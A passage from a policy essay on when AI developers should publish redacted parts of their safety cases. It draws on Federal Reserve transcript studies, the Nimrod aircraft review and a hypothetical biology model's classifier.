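Rahul Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, which cites Thompson, points out that elections can test officials only if voters have the information to judge them. A disclosure made the day after an election is therefore too late for that election, even if the policy is only a month old. The Blog of the APA (2026) objects to closed-door government because people can't hold officials to account without knowing what they do and why, and because secrecy shuts people out of decisions they should share in. Late release can eventually remedy the first problem but not the second, because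 nobody can take part in a decision that is already over.

In *Necessary but Illegitimate*, Mokrosinska also denies that necessity is enough to make a secret legitimate. On that view, a developer couldn't show that withholding the weakness in its classifier was legitimate just by showing that it had no choice. In *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, a dissertation that Thompson supervised, Bruno (2017) is more favorable to secrecy and treats it as a practice that can complement transparency.

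These arguments concern officials who answer to voters, but the chief executive of an AI company isn't elected. The people who could act on a released safety case are judges, regulators, legislators, directors, customers and employees, and they work to different timetables.

### What late release could achieve

A released passage could lead to a sanction, such as a fine, a dismissal or a damaged reputation, but only if the record shows who made the decision and someone has the power to punish that person. Anthropic's policy makes the decision easy to attribute because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on each Risk Report and on any deployment plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if its argument relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

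Release could also help victims get compensation. A victim has to connect the harm to the deployment, sue before the legal time limit runs out, and find a defendant that can still pay. Once a victim has sued, a court can order the developer to hand over the full text in confidence, so the victim may not need to wait for the release date. Publication matters more to people who don't yet know they have a claim.

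Late publication could also improve the developer's next decision. The developer's staff can already read the full text, so any improvement would have to come from outsiders who notice a mistake the staff keep making. These outsiders need to read the passage before the developer decides again, and the new decision has to be similar enough to the old one for their criticism to apply.

Finally, the prospect of release could lead to a more careful decision about deployment. Authors who expect strangers to read their reasoning may check it more thoroughly, or reconsider a launch they couldn't defend. Of the four benefits, only this one can come before the model goes on sale. For this to happen, the authors must believe that the developer will keep to the release date, care what readers will think of them then, and put their real reasons in the document.

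### What the Federal Reserve's transcripts changed

The best evidence on this last benefit comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the group of 19 officials that sets US interest rates. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts and later extended the policy to new ones, with a five-year delay. Alan Greenspan, then chairman, had told Congress he feared publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

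Researchers therefore have near-verbatim records of the same committee both when its members thought they were speaking in private and when they expected publication. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) asked whether the change made members less willing to disagree. At each of the 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded, and then the voting members voted. Meade and Stasavage recorded whether each member disagreed aloud.

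After 1993 members were less likely to challenge the proposal, even when the researchers allowed for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Their formal votes, which had always been public, showed no such change. This makes the result more convincing, because the transcripts gave members no new reason to vote differently. Meade and Stasavage's 2004 working paper had found the same reluctance when members discussed the likely direction of future policy.

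Committee members disagreed in private far more often than their votes showed. *The FOMC*, an article based on the same transcripts, gives an official dissent rate of 7.5%, compared with about 30% for disagreement over the short-term interest rate in discussion.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for a benefit of transparency as well as a cost. Members who expect outsiders to judge them might prepare better, which the economists call discipline, or avoid standing out, which they call conformity. The researchers used software that sorts text into topics and analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. Members prepare weeks ahead for the discussion of the economy, so discipline should show up there. Conformity is more likely in the policy discussion, where members respond more spontaneously to the chairman's proposal.

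A simple comparison shows that, in the policy discussion, members spoke about 30% more words each in the four years after the change than in the four years before it, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They also cited 45% more numbers. Hansen and colleagues read this as a move towards longer, scripted contributions with less back and forth.

Other things changed in those years, including the economy. The Fed also began to edit its transcripts lightly after 1993, which could have removed some short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with each other. A newcomer to the Fed has more of a reputation to make than someone with 20 more years there, so publicity should affect the newcomer more. Hansen and colleagues based the main analysis on the 19 people who were serving when the news broke.

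In the economic discussion, newcomers' use of numbers rose relative to veterans' by 48% of the earlier average, and newcomers raised a wider range of topics. In the policy discussion, they made 34% fewer statements and asked 52% fewer questions relative to veterans, and they became slightly more likely (3.5%) to go along with the chairman. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, nearly all of these differences disappeared, so the gap between newcomers and veterans was probably not already widening before the change.

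Hansen and colleagues weighed discipline against conformity by measuring members' influence, roughly as a search engine ranks web pages. A member was influential if colleagues, especially influential ones, took up topics the member had raised. After 1993, newcomers' influence over what the committee and Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by about 1% to 12%, depending on the measure. The researchers concluded that better preparation did at least as much good as conformity did harm, but they did not claim that interest rate decisions improved.

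The two studies agree that publicity made members more conformist, but the strength of the evidence depends on how disagreement is measured. When Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans using Meade and Stasavage's measure, the effect had the expected direction but was not statistically significant. They found a significant effect only with a finer measure of dissent derived from the topics. The studies disagree mainly about how to interpret the change. Meade and Stasavage warned that it may have let Greenspan's views dominate, whereas Hansen and colleagues thought earlier work had overlooked the gain in preparation.

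Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, suspected that the real debate had moved to private talks before the meeting. In their model, members who want to appear competent settle their disagreements over lunch or in a colleague's office, then present a united front for the transcript. If only some members attend the private talks, the committee may decide with less information than it would have had in a closed meeting. The researchers found the Fed's record broadly consistent with this.

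Hansen and colleagues doubted that private talks explained their results. Rules discourage the committee from meeting informally as a whole, although Greenspan visited the Washington-based governors before meetings. When the researchers dropped those governors and kept the presidents of the regional Fed banks, who work in other cities, their main results became stronger.

In a newer study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) examine 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. They estimate that publicity cut the governors' rate of disagreement with the chairman by about 10 percentage points, from 29%, and the regional presidents' rate by about 4 points. They then use a model of the members' preferences and information to estimate how often each recommendation suited the state of the economy. On that measure, publicity made recommendations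 better in recessions, worse in booms, and better overall, mainly because members suppressed their own leanings to look competent and unbiased. I trust the finding of conformity more than the overall gain, because the gain depends on the model being right and the conformity finding doesn't.

This evidence is particularly relevant to delayed release because members changed their behaviour in response to a publication date that was still years away. The data in the two main studies end in 1997, and the first transcripts recorded after the change could not come out before late 1998. Old transcripts were appearing, but no outsider had yet read what members said under the new rule.

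Like the committee, a safety case team is made up of specialists in a small field who care what their peers think of them. But committee members serve for long periods, so many could expect to be in office, or at least well known, when a transcript came out. The 19 people in the main sample accounted for about three-quarters of all member attendances over eight years. Staffing at AI companies changes faster. Anthropic replaced its first Responsible Scaling Officer about a year after it adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy.

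The team could also more easily keep its debate out of the written record. Private companies have no equivalent of the committee's rules on informal meetings, and a manager can ask staff to raise a worry by phone instead of in a draft. A release rule would need to cover what the company must write down as well as what it must publish.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe in a bay under the wing. The Nimrod fleet already had a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had drawn up most of it for the Ministry of Defence, whose project team finished it in 2005, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

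A military board of inquiry reported in December 2007. The Defence Secretary apologised, promised compensation and appointed a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to examine the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), criticised the safety case over several chapters. He called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and thought that a careful one would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident.

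The Nimrod Review found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards it identified "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and had not made the scale of this clear to its customer. The project team approved the work without examining it properly, and QinetiQ failed to act as a check. Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the aircraft must be safe because it had flown for 30 years, which meant the people writing the safety case were documenting a conclusion they had already reached.

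Haddon-Cave criticised all three organisations and named ten individuals. Five were from the Ministry of Defence, including two retired officers who had run its logistics organisation, General Sir Sam Cowan and Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger. Three worked for BAE Systems and two for QinetiQ. He could name them because the documents and interviews showed who had signed what.

The review is some evidence that a late reading of a safety case can still have consequences. It came out four years after the safety case was finished, but it damaged reputations, and the government set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate the safety of all military aircraft. The RAF retired its last Nimrods in 2011, so the lessons mostly benefited crews on other aircraft. The promise of compensation came earlier, after the board of inquiry, and didn't depend on the full reading.

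The Nimrod safety case became public only after 14 deaths, a finding about the cause and a minister's decision to appoint an outsider with access to the files. No schedule required its release. An equally bad safety case for an aircraft that had avoided an accident by luck would normally stay unread. This is a good argument for release dates, which apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. An expert who read the Nimrod's full list of hazards could have noticed that most were unresolved, without knowing that one would lead to a fire.

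The small group that produced the Nimrod safety case avoided the hard questions even though they didn't expect outside readers. Secrecy also didn't guarantee the frankness that Greenspan feared publicity would reduce. But one bad safety case can't show that publicity would have produced a good one.

### How Anthropic reviews its own past decisions

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required the company to describe in each Risk Report any noteworthy changes in its safety measures since the last report, including temporary lapses, and how they affected overall risk. The company must also report any goals it missed on its safety roadmap.

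Anthropic must also explain how it decided to deploy models that it used internally between reports, and whether those decisions "appear reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information". This duty covers only internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones through sabotage or automated research. It would not cover the public launch of the biology chat model, although that model would appear in the next regular report.

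The phrase "appear reasonable" could mean reasonable given what was known at the time or given what is known now. Suppose a developer launched its model because its tests suggested that ten people a year would get past the classifier, and a year later it learns that 200 did. The launch now looks like a mistake, but whether it was reasonable at the time depends on how good the tests were and whether anyone had questioned the figure of ten. Outsiders can judge that only from the original reasoning, since a later account comes from people who know how things turned out and may want to defend themselves.

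The February Risk Report was the first, so it had no earlier one to revisit. In August Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its bioweapon classifiers. The gap was open when the February report came out, and the report's readers learned of it six months later. Anthropic corrected the record without an accident or a court order. But the correction concerned a lapse in a safeguard, and Anthropic could make it without restoring a redacted passage or reconsidering a decision to deploy.

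The August report also shows that an account published after the fact can have gaps. Anthropic withheld details about one incident and about the weaknesses in its monitoring, and a reader might need those details to judge whether a past internal deployment had been reasonable.

The policy does not specify what happens if Anthropic concludes that a past decision was unreasonable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, so they have final approval of a review of their own decisions, though the board and the Trust also see it. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check can establish that Anthropic wrote a review, but the policy bars it from judging the substance.

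### One deployment, three release dates

Suppose the developer launches the biology chat model in January 2027. In March 2027 a stranger uses dangerous instructions from the model to injure someone. The developer could release the withheld passages after 6 months, 2 years or 25 years. In the table, the injured person is assumed to have two years to sue, the usual limit for personal injury in California.

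| | July 2027 (6 months) | January 2029 (2 years) | January 2052 (25 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model still in use? | Almost certainly | Perhaps by some business customers | Only if people have copies of the weights |
| Are the decision makers still in post? | Most of them | Some of them | Almost none |
| Can the injured person still sue? | Yes, for another 20 months | Yes, for another two months | No |
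| Is the reasoning still relevant? | Yes, the developer is probably still relying on it | The figures are out of date, but the standard of acceptable risk may survive | Mainly to historians |

After six months, the release could serve all four purposes. Regulators could still demand changes to a model that people are using, and a lawyer would have time to build a case. A developer that reported as often as Anthropic would have published one or two more reports by then, so criticism could still influence the third or fourth. But the other passages could be dangerous to publish, because the classifier's threshold may still be in use and the weakness may not have a fix.

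Two years is close to the working life of a model. GPT-4, for example, came out in March 2023 and left ChatGPT in April 2025, though business customers could still use it. By January 2029 the developer would have published four to eight more reports, and correcting the old figures would be of little use. Criticism of how the developer weighs risks could still matter if the developer uses the same approach for its newest model.

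Releasing the material after two years leaves victims little time to sue. If the injured person learns from the release that the developer had known of the weakness, their lawyer has two months to find an expert and file the claim. A victim injured in the model's first week would have about a week. A court might start the clock later if the victim couldn't reasonably have discovered the cause sooner, but victims can't count on that. A developer choosing a two-year date could give them more time by agreeing not to rely on the time limit until a year after the release.

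The European Union gives some victims longer to sue. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026, allows three years from when the victim should have known of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if an injury took a long time to appear. Safety case material released 25 years after the product went on sale would come out just as the longest of these periods ended.

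By 2052, then, release would do little to help victims or inform the developer's next decision. The retention periods in California and Europe would also have ended long before, so the text might no longer exist. The prospect of release could still make an author more careful if they care about how history will judge them, but probably less so than if they expected to be looking for a job when the passage comes out.

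The five-year publication delay at the Federal Reserve affected behaviour, so late publication can still influence the people who write a safety case. A developer would need to publish within a year or so for the material to be useful in sanctions and lawsuits. Publishing after two to five years might make the writers more careful, but it would be too late for most other purposes.

### The paragraph on remaining risk

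These delays matter less if the developer publishes the most useful passage at launch. In the safety case for the biology chat model, that is the paragraph explaining why the developer accepted the remaining risk. Suppose this paragraph has five sentences and uses the same made-up classifier figures as before. The table shows what the public and an attacker would learn from each sentence.

| Sentence | What the public learns | What an attacker learns |
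|---|---|---|
| The classifier lets through about 2 dangerous requests in 100. | How much risk the developer accepted | Almost nothing |
| A stricter setting would halve that but block five times as many harmless requests. | What the developer gave up, and for whose benefit | Almost nothing |
| One type of request gets through more often, because the classifier misreads a certain wording. | That the developer knew of the weakness | Where to start |
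| The developer expects to repair this within three months and thinks few people will find it first. | That the launch rested on a prediction, which outsiders can later check | That there is something to find |
| Two of the seven internal reviewers advised waiting for the repair, and the chief executive decided to launch. | Who decided, and against what advice | Nothing |

Only the third sentence would help much in an attack, so it is the only one the developer would need to trim until it repairs the weakness. The fourth sentence might encourage some people to look for the weakness, but attackers already assume that every classifier has weaknesses.

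The same paragraph would do most to establish responsibility. A victim's lawyer in a negligence case wants to know what risk the developer foresaw, what precaution it rejected and why. The second, fourth and fifth sentences answer those questions, but the exact threshold doesn't. Similarly, in the Nimrod case, the position of a hot pipe explained the fire, but Haddon-Cave mainly criticised people who had left hazards unresolved and signed the work off.

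The developer has the strongest motive to hide this paragraph, because it is the most likely to embarrass the company or lose it a lawsuit, yet there is little public safety reason to withhold it compared with the rest. An outside reviewer should therefore be suspicious if the developer redacts the whole paragraph on safety grounds.

The Federal Reserve studies suggest that readers could learn less if the developer publishes it at once. If reviewers know that outsiders will soon read who objected, the two dissenters in the fifth sentence might keep quiet, particularly if they are new. The company's lawyers might also rewrite the other sentences so that no one could quote them in court.

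The Bank of England's interest rate committee debates freely on the first day of its meetings, and on the second its members read out prepared explanations of their positions. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues concluded that publishing the prepared explanations should make members argue better, while publishing the free debate would risk making it sterile.

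An AI developer could make a similar distinction. At launch, it could publish the finished paragraph with the name of the person who decided, since Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer already carry that responsibility publicly. It could report the objections at the same time without names, for example "two of seven reviewers advised waiting". It could release the full exchanges after a few years, or show them only to an outside reviewer. Conformity at the Fed seems to come from members' concern for their own reputations, so withholding names should remove much of the pressure to agree. In a small team, though, colleagues may guess who objected, and managers will usually know.
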